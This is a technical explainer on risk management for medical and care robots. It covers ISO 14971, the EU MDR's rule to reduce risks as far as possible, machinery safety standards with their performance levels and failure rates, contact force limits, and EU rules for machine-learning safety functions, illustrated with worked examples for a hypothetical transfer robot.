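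BSI's *Medical device software guidance on the application of ISO 14971*, the British edition of an international technical report written for the standard's previous version, recommends judging most software risks this way. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, instead advises manufacturers to estimate the actual probability of software defects. This is hard for a robot that has never been used, but becomes more realistic as a fleet accumulates millions of transfers.

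A separate rule in IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, adds to the confusion by requiring manufacturers to assume that software fails with a probability of 1. The Johner Institute explains that the 2015 amendment limits this assumption to assigning the software a safety class. According to *IEC 62304*, a page by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, class A software cannot injure anyone, class B software could cause an injury that is not serious, and class C software could kill or seriously injure someone. The class determines how much work the developers must do to comply.

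Suppose the robot's grip slips only when the software misjudges the grip and a mechanical latch also fails. Each failure occurs independently in 1 in 100 transfers, so *P1* is 1 in 10,000, as before. If the software is assumed to fail every time, *P1* becomes 1 in 100, and the probability of a fracture becomes 1 in 10,000 transfers. In the same matrix, the risk rises from Remote to Probable. Only the latch and the chance that a slip does no harm now limit the risk. This result helps the manufacturer decide how rigorously to develop the software, but the 292 fractures a year it implies are not a prediction.

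Haimerl and Reich (2025) point out in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* that neither ISO 14971 nor the 2020 guide contains anything specific to machine learning. ISO added a supplement on the subject, ISO/TS 24971-2, in 2026.

### Ranking the hazards of a mammography robot

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, ranked a care robot's hazards without using probabilities. Their prototype, MammoBot, has two arms that hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, which staff cannot do themselves because of the radiation. The team worked with radiographers, engineers and representatives of people with spinal injuries to draw a flow chart of the procedure, from starting the system to releasing the patient.

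They analysed the chart with two established methods. With SHARD, they considered what would happen at each step if the system omitted it, performed it without cause, performed it too early or too late, or used a wrong value. With STPA, they looked for unsafe actions by people, such as a radiographer triggering the X-ray before the patient is still, or a patient moving away before the arms have returned to rest.

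SHARD produced 77 possible deviations, of which the team rated 33 High, 19 Medium, 11 Low and 14 Annoyance. STPA added 35 unsafe actions, including 19 rated High, and seven common errors such as trusting the automation too much. The ratings reflected how severe and immediate the consequences would probably be, not how often the events would occur. High covered any direct or credible path to patient harm, so it included both a stop command that the robot does not recognise and an arm that lets go while the patient is still leaning on it.

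Such a ranking cannot show which of the 33 High deviations to fix first, but it still led to useful changes. Many of the hazards arose while every component was working, because someone acted at the wrong moment. Stefanakos and colleagues tightened all 19 of their original requirements and added eight. One requires the system to wait a minimum time after any change of posture before allowing an X-ray. This guards against a hurried radiographer and doesn't require an estimate of how often radiographers hurry. The team worked from a model of the procedure, not from clinical use, and presented the new requirements as a starting point for testing.

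### Safe design before warnings

After estimating a risk, the manufacturer compares it with the criteria in its plan. If the risk is too high, ISO 14971 gives an order of priority for reducing it, based on how well each kind of measure generally works. Inherently safe design comes first, then protective measures such as guards and alarms, and finally information and training.

The guide gives the example of a ventilator whose software could force too much air into a patient's lungs. The best solution is a blower that cannot produce a dangerous pressure. The next best is a valve that releases excess pressure, and the weakest is an instruction to use only the manufacturer's hose. For the transfer robot, the equivalents might be a cradle that supports the resident even if the grip opens, a sensor that detects a slip and lowers the resident, and training for carers. The cradle would work however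 often the software made mistakes, which is a major advantage if nobody can estimate the software's error rate.

The manufacturer must verify that each measure is in place and works, then estimate the risk again. If the sensor prevented nine in ten fractures, the fleet would break about one hip every three and a half years. The manufacturer would also have to look for new risks, such as a false alarm that leaves a resident hanging in mid-air. If a safety measure is always part of the design, van Vroonhoven discourages estimating the risk without it. That estimate would describe a robot that nobody intends to sell, and would mainly make the risk reduction look impressive.

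Cost has a limited role. The guide allows a manufacturer to treat a measure as impracticable if it would make the device too expensive to be available to patients. It warns against using this argument to justify unnecessary risk and, unlike HSE, does not suggest ratios of cost to benefit.

### Benefits and overall residual risk

If a risk still fails the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis. A manufacturer with lenient criteria may therefore never need one for any individual risk. The analysis relies on the judgement of a team that usually includes medical experts. The guide recommends considering whether another device, such as a hoist in the case of the transfer robot, could provide the same benefit with less risk. Savings on wages do not count as a benefit, but the guide includes health benefits to people other than the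 patient, so fewer back injuries among carers arguably count.

If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to redesign the robot, narrow its intended use (for example, by excluding residents with brittle bones), or abandon the product.

The manufacturer must also weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits, even if each individual risk is acceptable. A manufacturer could keep each risk in a low-probability row by dividing its hazards finely enough. Suppose the robot can break a hip in 20 ways, each with a probability of one in a million per transfer. Each risk is Remote on the sample scale, but together they are Occasional and cause 58 fractures a year.

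The guide allows manufacturers to combine the probabilities of a single kind of harm in this way, but not to combine those of bruises, fractures and deaths, because these differ in severity. It has no preferred method for judging the overall residual risk. Its suggestions include comparing the device with similar products, checking whether many risks lie close to the limit, and consulting experts who did not design the device. The manufacturer must then tell users about any significant residual risks and review the whole risk management process before the first sale.

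### Checking the estimate after sale

After sale, the manufacturer must actively collect information about the device and similar products, not just wait for complaints. It looks for hazards it missed and for signs that harm is more frequent or severe than it estimated. The guide recommends statistical methods for this. If the transfer robot's true rate is one fracture in a million transfers, the fleet has about a 5% chance of a year with no fractures, so one such year proves little. Eight or more fractures would occur by chance in about 1 year in 100, and would be a strong reason to suspect that the estimate was too low.

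The manufacturer then has to reassess the risk, consider further measures, and decide whether robots already in nursing homes need correcting or removing. It may have to do this even if its estimate was right. If another company starts selling a transfer robot that causes far fewer hip fractures, the state of the art has changed, and three fractures a year may no longer be acceptable.

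## Risk reduction "as far as possible" in EU medical device law

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer may stop reducing a risk once the risk meets the manufacturer's own criteria. Annex I of the EU MDR is stricter and requires manufacturers to reduce every risk, with no exception for expensive measures, until further reduction would worsen the balance between the device's benefits and its risks.

### The rules in Annex I

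Five of Annex I's numbered requirements govern how much residual risk a device may have. Under requirement 1, the risks must be both acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection. The manufacturer must consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, which BSI explains as what people currently accept as good practice, not necessarily the most advanced technology.

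Requirement 2 defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as doing so "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", so the manufacturer may stop when further reduction would worsen that ratio. Requirement 3 makes risk management a continuous process, so reports from robots in use can change the manufacturer's view of what is acceptable. Requirement 4 ranks safe design above protective measures and warnings, much as ISO 14971 does. It also requires the residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Under requirement 8, the manufacturer must minimise all known and foreseeable risks, and the remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits.

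Requirement 1 mentions only benefits to the patient, while requirement 8 mentions benefits to "the patient and/or user". A carer who operates a transfer robot is a user, so avoiding back injuries to her counts as a benefit under requirement 8, but not under a literal reading of requirement 1. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), part of the proposed revision of the MDR, leave all five requirements unchanged.

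### Seven deviations from the directives

The rule in requirement 2 followed a dispute about the directives that the MDR replaced. ISO 14971 was a harmonised standard, so authorities presumed that a manufacturer who followed it met the legal requirements it covered. In November 2010, the Commission formally objected to several harmonised standards, including ISO 14971. O'Leary (2023), who teaches risk management, traces the objection to a complaint from Sweden in the forum post *14971 and AFAP*.

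The European standards bodies kept the standard's rules unchanged but added annexes on where those rules fell short of EU law. Annex ZA of EN ISO 14971:2012, which dealt with the main medical device directive, listed seven "content deviations". The last column of the table below follows NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR*, in which a former notified-body auditor compares the MDR with the 2019 edition of the standard.

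| Subject | What the standard allowed | What Annex ZA required | Gap under the MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | Discarding them | Reducing and weighing every risk | Remains |
| Acceptable risk | A threshold set by the manufacturer | No threshold before reducing and weighing all risks | Remains |
| Cost | ALARP, including economic considerations | Reduction without regard to cost | Remains |
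| Benefit-risk analysis | Analysis only of risks that failed the criteria | Analysis of each risk and of all risks together | Remains for individual risks |
| Further measures | Stopping at an acceptable level | Using every type of measure that improves safety | Remains |
| Safe design | An undefined "inherent safety by design" | Safe design and construction | Closed |
| Information for users | Counting it as a reduction in risk | Not counting it | Closed |

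O'Leary explains the third deviation by saying that ALARP has a technical and an economic component, while "as far as possible" has only the technical one.

One reason for the rule on negligible risks is that small risks add up across products as well as within one robot. In *The risk benefit misdirection* and a companion essay, Selvey (2018) imagines 350 million Americans with 20 electrical devices each. If every device had ten serious hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing someone, the devices would kill 70,000 people a year.

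The MDR closed the gap over whether information can reduce risk. It treats warnings and training that help people avoid a hazard as risk reduction, and separately requires manufacturers to tell users about the risk that remains. A manufacturer that trains carers to check the sling before each lift may count the falls this prevents, but it may not count any reduction for a leaflet that only tells residents that falls happen.

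### What changed in 2019 and 2021

According to BSI, the 2019 edition dropped the annex that had explained ALARP and caused many of the deviations. O'Leary points out that ALARP remains in a note, and a manufacturer selling outside the EU may still choose it.

The European amendment, EN ISO 14971:2019/A11:2021, replaced the list of deviations with a general condition that the manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk must comply with the MDR. Where the standard and the MDR define a term differently, the MDR's definition prevails. The amendment also lists seven phrases that the MDR uses for risk reduction, from "minimized" to "reduced to the lowest possible level", and manufacturers are to follow whichever one applies. O'Leary complains that this does not resolve the confusion, though he finds that most notified bodies work from requirements 2 and 8.

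BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* confirms that the amendment did not change the standard's technical content. The amendment's tables match the standard to requirements 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9, but not to requirements 1 and 2. The maker of a transfer robot could therefore follow every step of ISO 14971 and still break the law by stopping risk reduction too early.

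### A second sensor and a slower lift

Suppose the maker of the invented transfer robots has fitted the £200 contact sensor, which cut each robot's yearly probability of fatally crushing someone to 0.000005. A second arm sensor would halve that again but cost £2,000 per robot. It would prevent 0.025 deaths in 1,000 robots over ten years, a benefit worth £50,000, for £2 million, or 40 times the benefit. If each sensor also halved the number of injuries, the second would prevent about seven, and the ratio of cost to benefit would still be nearly 8. HSE's rule of thumb for a low risk to the public is a ratio of 2, so under ALARP the maker could probably leave the second sensor out.

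Under requirement 2, the maker has to fit the sensor. The robot lifts residents equally well with or without it, so fitting it lowers the risk without reducing the benefit. The £2,000 cost, about 7 pence per transfer over the robot's ten years, doesn't enter the comparison. The answer would change only if the sensor caused harm itself, for example by stopping the lift so often that residents were left hanging.

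Slower movement is different because it reduces one risk and increases another. An arm moving at half speed hits someone with a quarter of the energy, but the resident hangs in the sling for twice as long, which gives the grip more time to slip. Suppose the fleet causes one injury per million transfers, and that the ten injuries in every ten million transfers are eight from impacts and two from slips. If impact injuries fall in proportion to energy and slip injuries rise in proportion to time, the totals are as follows.

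| Time in the air | Impact injuries | Slip injuries | Total per 10 million transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 minutes | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| 4 minutes | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

On these figures, the maker should slow the lift to two minutes but no further. A three-minute lift would reduce impacts more but injure more people in total. If residents find the extra time frightening or painful, the best speed is somewhat higher.

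ALARP would probably allow the one-minute lift. HSE lets a maker count lost productivity, and adding a minute to each transfer takes 2.92 million minutes of carers' time a year. At £15 an hour, that time costs £730,000. The extra minute prevents 1.2 injuries, worth about £33,000 at HSE's value for a worker's injury.

Taking the word "ratio" too literally can mislead a maker. Going from one minute to two cuts injuries by 40%, so the ratio of benefit to risk would improve even if residents lost 39% of the benefit. That would be a bad trade for a robot that helps thousands of people for every one it hurts. It makes more sense to check whether the harm prevented outweighs the benefit lost, although the MDR gives no unit for measuring either.

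### Whether "possible" has an end

The main objection to the EU rule is that engineers can nearly always add another safety measure. In the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), notified bodies and industry associations complained that a strict reading never lets manufacturers stop reducing risk and may deprive patients of safe and affordable devices.

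If each extra sensor halved the remaining risk, the tenth would prevent about 0.0001 deaths across the fleet in ten years, at a cost of £20 billion per death prevented. Requirement 2 gives no obvious reason to leave it out unless it interferes with the lift. If nursing homes then kept lifting residents by hand because of the price, those residents would lose the robot's benefit altogether. That loss is hard to fit into requirement 8, which covers the benefit of a device in normal use, not the benefit lost when a device isn't bought.

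The group suggested that a manufacturer could stop reducing risk when it had met recognised standards for its type of device, or when further measures no longer improved safety. If no standard existed, it could draw its criteria from historical data and best medical practice. As a legal argument, the group cited an introductory recital in the old directive, under which "reducing" risk was to be interpreted in light of "technical and economical considerations", provided these were compatible with a high level of protection. The Commission did not accept the paper.

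The legal argument is weaker now because none of the MDR's 101 recitals repeats that sentence. Legislators dropped the earlier wording about cost and added a definition that mentions only benefit and risk. The Johner Institute accordingly tells manufacturers that economic considerations must play no role in minimising risk. This seems the better reading, though the five requirements do not expressly forbid considering cost.

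Cost can still influence how much risk reduction is required, through its effect on the state of the art. If every maker of transfer robots omits a second sensor because of its price, fitting one is not accepted good practice, and a manufacturer can argue that its robot is as safe as any other on the market. BSI accepts that a device's cost may influence the evidence on the state of the art, but it rejects cost as a reason for accepting unnecessary risk. The manufacturer's argument also fails once a competitor sells a robot with the second sensor.

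The reply to the objection is that excluding cost protects patients from the manufacturer's own calculation. The manufacturer pays for the sensor and also estimates how many deaths it would prevent, but the resident is the one who would be injured. Under ALARP, a manufacturer that underestimated the probability of a crushing injury might wrongly leave the sensor out, whereas the EU rule would still require it because it reduces the risk either way. Even the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group agreed that manufacturers must not trade safety against business interests.

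This is a good reason to ignore cost when deciding whether to add a second sensor, which reduces risk at a modest price, but it does not help decide whether to add a tenth. For that decision, a notified body and a manufacturer will presumably rely on the state of the art, which in effect lets the industry's past decisions about cost set the limit without anyone recording the calculation.

### Benefit as a last check

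Manufacturers can also use the duty to weigh risks against benefits as an excuse for doing too little. Selvey audited a hearing-aid company whose device could produce 140 decibels. The company found a study in which about 6% of users lost hearing even with ordinary 120-decibel aids. It replied that without an aid these people would effectively go deaf anyway, and that the other 94% were happy, so the benefits far outweighed the risks.

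Selvey imagines a software feature costing five cents that could cut the injury rate from 6% to 1%. The company should add it, but weighing benefit against risk would give it no reason to, because the aid passes that test with or without the feature. Selvey concludes that a manufacturer should first take every practicable measure and only then ask whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The transfer robot has the same problem. Its benefits in 2.92 million lifts a year would probably outweigh three broken hips, and perhaps thirty, so passing the test does not show whether the second sensor is worth fitting.

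Requirements 2 and 8 support this order, since the manufacturer must both minimise the risks and show that the benefits outweigh them. But Selvey goes too far when he says that benefit plays no part in the decision to reduce a risk. He reached that view by working out how much cash to carry in his wallet, where the benefit stayed constant. The benefit also stays constant with the sensor, but a slower lift may change it, so the manufacturer has to consider benefit when choosing the speed.

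Selvey also differs from the EU rule on cost. He regards high cost and competition as valid reasons for calling a measure impracticable, but awkward to put in a regulatory file, and he notes that ISO 14971 does not require a record of the reasons. A maker that rejects a sensor because of its price therefore has a motive to write about the robot's benefits instead.

### What a notified body examines

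A notified body is supposed to catch this. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group told assessors to check that the manufacturer had put safe design before warnings, reduced all risks to an acceptable level and weighed the combined risks against the benefits. It also told them to look for evidence that safety information works. For the transfer robot, an assessor might ask why the manufacturer rejected a second sensor, or whether carers who read the instructions check the sling.

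According to NAMSA, notified bodies often find that a manufacturer has missed risks, has not reduced risks as far as possible, or has used its acceptance criteria to avoid considering further measures. Notified bodies can make unannounced visits and test devices, but much of their work is reading the manufacturer's own estimates. For class IIa devices, they must read the technical file for at least one representative device in each category, but not for every model.

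How much a notified body examines depends on the device's class.

| Class | Notified body's role before sale |
|---|---|
| I | None for most devices |
| I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Checks only the sterility, measurement or reuse |
| IIa and IIb | Compulsory |
| III | Compulsory, with the strictest demands for clinical evidence |

For some devices, an expert panel also reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. These include most class IIb powered devices that give patients medicines, so this review could apply to a robot that administers drugs.

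A transfer robot that falls into class I, as an ordinary hoist does, gets none of this scrutiny. The MDR's recitals justify leaving the assessment of class I devices to the manufacturer by the "low level of vulnerability" associated with such devices. That description does not fit a machine that holds a frail person in the air well. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance Notes for Manufacturers of Class I Medical Devices* (2019) still require the manufacturer to meet Annex I, run a risk management system, evaluate the clinical evidence and prepare technical documentation, which it must show to the authorities on request.

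If the robot also weighed the resident and displayed the weight in kilograms, it would probably count as a measuring device. A notified body would then have to check the scale's accuracy, but not the robot's grip.

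## Failure-rate targets for safety functions in machinery standards

Neither ISO 14971 nor the MDR sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Machinery standards set a narrower numerical limit on how often a protective function, such as an arm's automatic stop on contact, may fail dangerously. An engineer can calculate that rate from data on switches, controllers and brakes, without estimating how many residents the robot will injure.

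### From a hazard to a safety function

ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. *Machine Safety*, a Norwegian university compendium (Lundteigen, 2026), sets out its steps. The maker defines who will use the machine, where and for how long, then lists the hazards, estimates each risk and decides whether to reduce it. Risk-reducing measures follow the same order of priority as in ISO 14971. One sample method ranks risks from 1 to 6 but does not define which ranks are acceptable. Lundteigen suggests that makers could use ALARP to decide this.

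Machinery engineers estimate risk as if the machine had no protective measures yet. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide for the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), emphasises this point. Van Vroonhoven discourages the practice for medical devices, but it is useful for machinery because the unprotected risk determines how reliable the protection must be.

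A protective measure that depends on the control system is a safety function. It includes every part from the sensor to the component that carries out the action. On a hypothetical transfer robot, the contact stop consists of a sensor that detects pressure on the arm, a controller that processes the signal, and drives and brakes that halt the arm. Padding on the arm also protects the resident, but it is not a safety function because it works without the controller.

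### The risk graph

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, uses a risk graph to set a required performance level (PL), from a to e. The level depends on how severe the injury would be (slight and normally reversible, or serious), how much people are exposed to the hazard (seldom or briefly, or often or for long), and whether they could avoid the harm.

| Exposure | Avoiding the harm | Slight injury | Serious injury |
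|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom or short | Possible under specific conditions | a | c |
| Seldom or short | Scarcely possible | b | d |
| Frequent or long | Possible under specific conditions | b | d |
| Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | c | e |

The standard labels the two answers on avoidance P1 and P2. These labels are unrelated to the probabilities P1 and P2 in ISO 14971.

Each level corresponds to a band of PFH, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure prevents the safety function from operating when needed, or makes it less likely to operate (BSI, 2023). A related standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) with matching bands. The last column applies each band to the invented fleet of 1,000 robots, which together run for 5.84 million powered hours a year.

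| PL | PFH | SIL | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻⁴ | None | 58 to 584 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 18 to 58 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to just under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 6 to 18 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.6 to 6 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.06 to 0.6 |

### A resident who cannot move away

The severity of injury is easy to judge for the contact stop. It is serious, because an arm that keeps pressing could break a person's rib or kill them.

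Exposure is harder to classify. According to Hauke and colleagues, it is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and long if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. The transfer robot handles a resident once every two hours. A twentieth of its 16-hour day is 48 minutes, or 6 minutes for each of its 8 transfers. The exposure is short if the arm is close to the resident only during a two-minute lift, but long if fitting the sling and settling her in the chair bring the total to ten minutes. A maker that counted only transfer time as operating time would also have to call the exposure long, because the resident is within reach for almost all of that time.

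The graph's treatment of avoidance reflects its origins in factories. Hauke and colleagues consider harm avoidable if a machine moves slowly and the operator has room to step aside. A resident in a sling has no room to do so, and she may be unable to move or to notice the danger. Avoidance is therefore scarcely possible for her at any speed, because she can't use the extra time a slower arm gives her.

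The manufacturer might argue that a carer standing beside the person receiving care can intervene, which could count if the carer could pull the robot's arm away by hand. Pressing a stop button is a weaker argument, because Hauke and colleagues exclude ways of limiting harm that rely on control components, which might also fail.

The required performance level therefore depends heavily on which person the maker assumes. A healthy adult with a short exposure gives PL c, an immobile resident with the same exposure gives PL d, and an immobile resident with a long exposure gives PL e. The highest permissible failure rate falls by a factor of 30 from PL c to PL e.

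IEC 62061 replaces the graph with a points system, and the two methods can give different results. In Lundteigen's version, the contact stop falls in the most severe category because death is possible. The transfer robot would score 4 or 5 points for exposure, depending on its duration, 3 if a dangerous contact is "possible", and 5 if avoidance is impossible. The total of 12 or 13 requires SIL 3, which has the same failure-rate band as PL e. For a short exposure, ISO 13849-1 requires only PL d, so its failure-rate limit is ten times higher. Lundteigen notes that the maker may choose either standard.

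The maker can also lower the required level by one if reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines indicates that a dangerous event is improbable. The lowered level may not be below that of the comparable machines. A new kind of care robot has no such history, so its maker would have little basis for the reduction.

### How a design reaches its target

To find the PFH of a safety function, engineers add the rates of its sensor, controller and final components. The result depends partly on which components they include. Suppose a robot arm's sensor and controller each fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and each of its six joint drives at 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c. If only two of the drives can press the arm against the resident, and engineers count only those two, the total falls to 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the same hardware reaches PL d.

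Hauke and colleagues recommend counting only the movements that endanger a person at a given spot. In their example, a guard door has five drives behind it, and only the two dangerous ones count. This is reasonable for a production line with separate drives. For an arm whose joints all move together, the maker would need to show that the joints left out of the count can't crush anyone.

Duplicating components helps, but less than one might expect. If two identical channels each fail undetected at a rate *λ*, and either alone can stop the arm, Lundteigen gives the combined rate as:

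PFH = ((1 − *β*)*λ*)²*T* + *βλ*

*T* is the time between inspections, and *β* is the share of failures that disable both channels at once, as a power surge can. A single channel with *λ* = 10⁻⁶ just misses PL d. With two such channels, a yearly inspection and a *β* of 5%, the PFH is about 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, low enough for PL e. Shared causes account for 86% of this rate, so a third identical channel would reduce it only slightly.

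The PFH also omits dangerous failures that the machine detects itself, if it then enters a safe state, usually by stopping. Stopping is safe for a saw, but a transfer robot that stops halfway through a lift leaves someone hanging, and its maker has to decide whether that counts as safe. Hauke and colleagues require extra protection, such as a mechanical brake, where gravity could bring down a load when the power is off. They also allow a separate safety function for power cuts, possibly with a lower level because power is normally available.

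### From six failures a year to injuries

At the upper limit of PL d, one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet's contact stops would have about six such failures a year. Most of these need not injure anyone, because a failed stop causes harm only if the arm presses on somebody. The number of injuries depends on how quickly someone finds each fault.

Suppose a robot needs its contact stop once in 1,000 transfers, or about three times a year, and 1 in 10 of those contacts would injure the resident if the arm kept moving. Suppose also that carers notice the fault the first time the arm fails to stop.

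| Check that finds a broken stop | Failures that meet a contact before the check | Expected injuries in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Every morning | 0.4% | One in about 430 years |
| Once a year | 68% | One in about two and a half years |

The hardware and its PL are the same in both rows, so a care home could raise this part of the risk by a factor of about 170 just by skipping the morning check. Even the higher figure is small compared with the three injuries a year assumed for the whole fleet, but each of the robot's other safety functions has its own permitted failure rate.

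The number of injuries also depends on how often the arm makes dangerous contact. If a change to the arm's motion-planning software made it press on residents ten times as often, injuries under daily checks would rise about tenfold, but the PFH of the contact stop would not change.

ISO 13849-1 takes some account of how often a safety function is needed. It normally requires single-channel designs with automatic testing to test the function at least 100 times as often as the machine needs it. Daily testing meets this requirement if contact occurs once every 125 days, but not if it occurs every 12 or 13 days. The maker would notice the shortfall only by recalculating how often the stop is needed.

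### ISO 13482 and robots outside the factory

ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 apply to machinery in general, while ISO 13482 is specific to personal care robots. The edition of ISO 13482 in force dates from 2014. Its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers hazards such as collisions, loads that make the robot tip over, and autonomous decisions. For each, it generally lists safe design measures, then safeguards, information for users and checks that the measures work. A binding annex sets performance requirements for safety functions, and the chapter on control systems covers stopping, speed, force and the sensing of people and floors. Where the technical rules in ISO 13482 differ from those in the general standards, ISO 13482 takes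 precedence. A maker that departs from the specified measures must do its own risk assessment to find suitable alternatives.

The revised ISO 13482 adds cybersecurity, data privacy and robots that use lifts, and gives wearable robots their own chapter. It removes the clauses on robots that carry people and excludes medical applications. It therefore suits the transfer robot much less well than the hospital delivery robot, which has no medical purpose and may well use lifts. For robots that move patients between bed and wheelchair, Eide and Holt point to ISO 10535, a standard for hoists. The maker of a transfer robot can still use ISO 13849-1 to design the contact stop, but the revised ISO 13482 will not specify the stop's performance level.

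### Contact limits for healthy workers

A contact stop also needs a limit on how hard the arm may press before it stops. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people. According to The Robot Report, the revised ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now incorporates that specification, with the limits in ISO 10218-2:2025.

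The 2016 specification divides the body into 29 areas. It allows a clamping force of 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 110 on the abdomen. The pressure on the breastbone may reach 120 newtons per square centimetre. The specification generally doubles these limits for a brief bump, though Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, notes that it permits no impacts to the head or neck. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* gives the underlying principle that unintended contact must not exceed the onset of pain and that even slight injuries are unacceptable.

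According to DGUV, researchers at the University of Mainz measured the load at which pain begins in 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers. They fixed each body part in place and pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it, increasing the load almost linearly. They repeated this three times at each of 29 places on the body.

The experiment supports only some of the limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* points out that the pressure values are suitable only when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. The values for blunt contact came from published literature, and the specification treated them as preliminary. However, DGUV's *Pain threshold map* reports that the Mainz project supplied force limits as well. Fraunhofer IFF later tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a plunger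 and calculated replacement limits from the results. Its final report for DGUV says the older limits had not been verified in experiments on human subjects.

Nobody in the Mainz study was over 66 or ill. In a healthy adult, pain normally begins well before injury, which leaves a margin of safety. That margin may be much smaller in a resident with brittle bones or fragile skin. A resident with nerve damage may feel no pain, and one with dementia may be unable to report it. A manufacturer that wanted to protect such people would need lower limits, but could not calculate them from the study's data on metalworkers.

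The limits also concern accidental contact, whereas a care robot presses on people deliberately. Stefanakos and colleagues concluded from tests with a weighted mannequin that the arms of their mammography robot need a payload of 8 to 14 kilograms, or a supporting force of roughly 80 to 140 newtons. The top of this range is about the limit for clamping a worker's chest. A stop triggered by total force alone could not distinguish firm support from the start of a crushing injury.

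Eide and Holt propose measuring the difference from the planned force instead. Their robot would respond within 200 milliseconds to a deviation of more than 15% and interrupt the transfer if the unexpected force exceeded 50 newtons. They have not validated these proposed thresholds on patients. The approach makes sense for a robot that has to hold somebody, but it relies on the plan being right. If the robot has misjudged the resident's posture and plans to push on a fractured shoulder, the measured force may still match the plan.

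### Harm without a failed component

The PFH covers random hardware faults, such as a worn switch or a failed circuit. For systematic faults, such as mistakes in software or operating instructions, ISO 13849-1 instead sets requirements for how engineers specify, design, test and modify the system. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the lowest failure rate is useless if designers have overlooked something fundamental.

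Suppose the transfer robot's camera model classifies the sling as secure although one strap has slipped off the resident's leg. The robot lifts her, and she slides out and may break her hip. No safety function failed, because the contact stop was working and nothing pressed on her to trigger it. The camera, processor and motors also worked as designed. The fall therefore adds nothing to the PFH.

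The standard's process requirements apply only to the safety-related parts of the control system, so they may not cover the model's mistake, even though it could be called a systematic fault because somebody designed and trained the model. Hauke and colleagues note that the other parts, which run the machine's normal operation, are generally far larger. If a manufacturer puts the camera model among those other parts, neither the failure rate nor the process requirements cover it. The general risk assessment under ISO 12100 should still identify the fall as a hazard, but it provides no rate for it.

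The maker could add a safety function that blocks the lift unless the sling is secure. If simple switches on the buckles can detect every unsafe position, ISO 13849-1 works well because the function fails mainly when its hardware fails. If only a camera model can recognise a badly seated resident, the PFH covers the camera's circuits and the processor but leaves out how often the model misclassifies the image. A system with a hardware failure rate low enough for PL e could still allow one unsafe lift in a hundred. EU law places specific duties on makers that use machine learning in a safety function.

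## EU machinery and AI rules for learned safety functions

The maker of a hospital delivery robot can normally declare for itself that the robot complies with EU machinery law. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, removes that option if the robot relies on certain kinds of machine learning to protect people, and requires a notified body to review the learned safety function. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a duty to judge the remaining risk acceptable. This duty is due to apply in August 2028, through different legal routes for machines and medical devices.

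### When a machine needs outside review

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need special assessment procedures. Items 5 and 6 of Part A cover systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Item 5 applies to safety components sold separately, such as a camera unit that recognises people and stops the vehicle carrying it. Item 6 applies to machines with such a system built in, and the notified body reviews only that system.

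The maker can choose among three procedures. The notified body can examine the design as a type, after which the maker controls its own production. Alternatively, the notified body can assess the maker's whole quality system or examine each machine individually. A robot maker that buys a certified component does not need a second review merely because it builds the component into a robot.

Recital 54 of the Machinery Regulation gives the legislators' concern that the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of such systems could make harm much more likely and more serious. The Commission can add other products to Part A if they present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one of four conditions, one of which is uncertainty in the existing methods of assessing risk for a new technology. A notified body faces the same uncertainty, so it can give a second opinion on the maker's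 estimate but has no better method of estimating the risk.

Items 5 and 6 also cover only safety functions, not the robot's normal operation. They therefore exclude a learned route planner that might steer a delivery robot too close to a staircase. They also exclude a camera model that checks a transfer robot's sling, if the maker classes the model as part of normal operation.

### Limits on what a machine may learn

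Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, which apply whether or not a notified body reviews the machine. Its general principles require the maker to assess hazards foreseeable at the time of sale "as an intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. If a delivery robot learns faster routes from experience, its maker has to consider before the sale what else the robot might learn, such as cutting corners close to doorways. Recital 32 extends the assessment to software updates that the maker foresees. The duty does not cover unplanned changes, though these may count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment.

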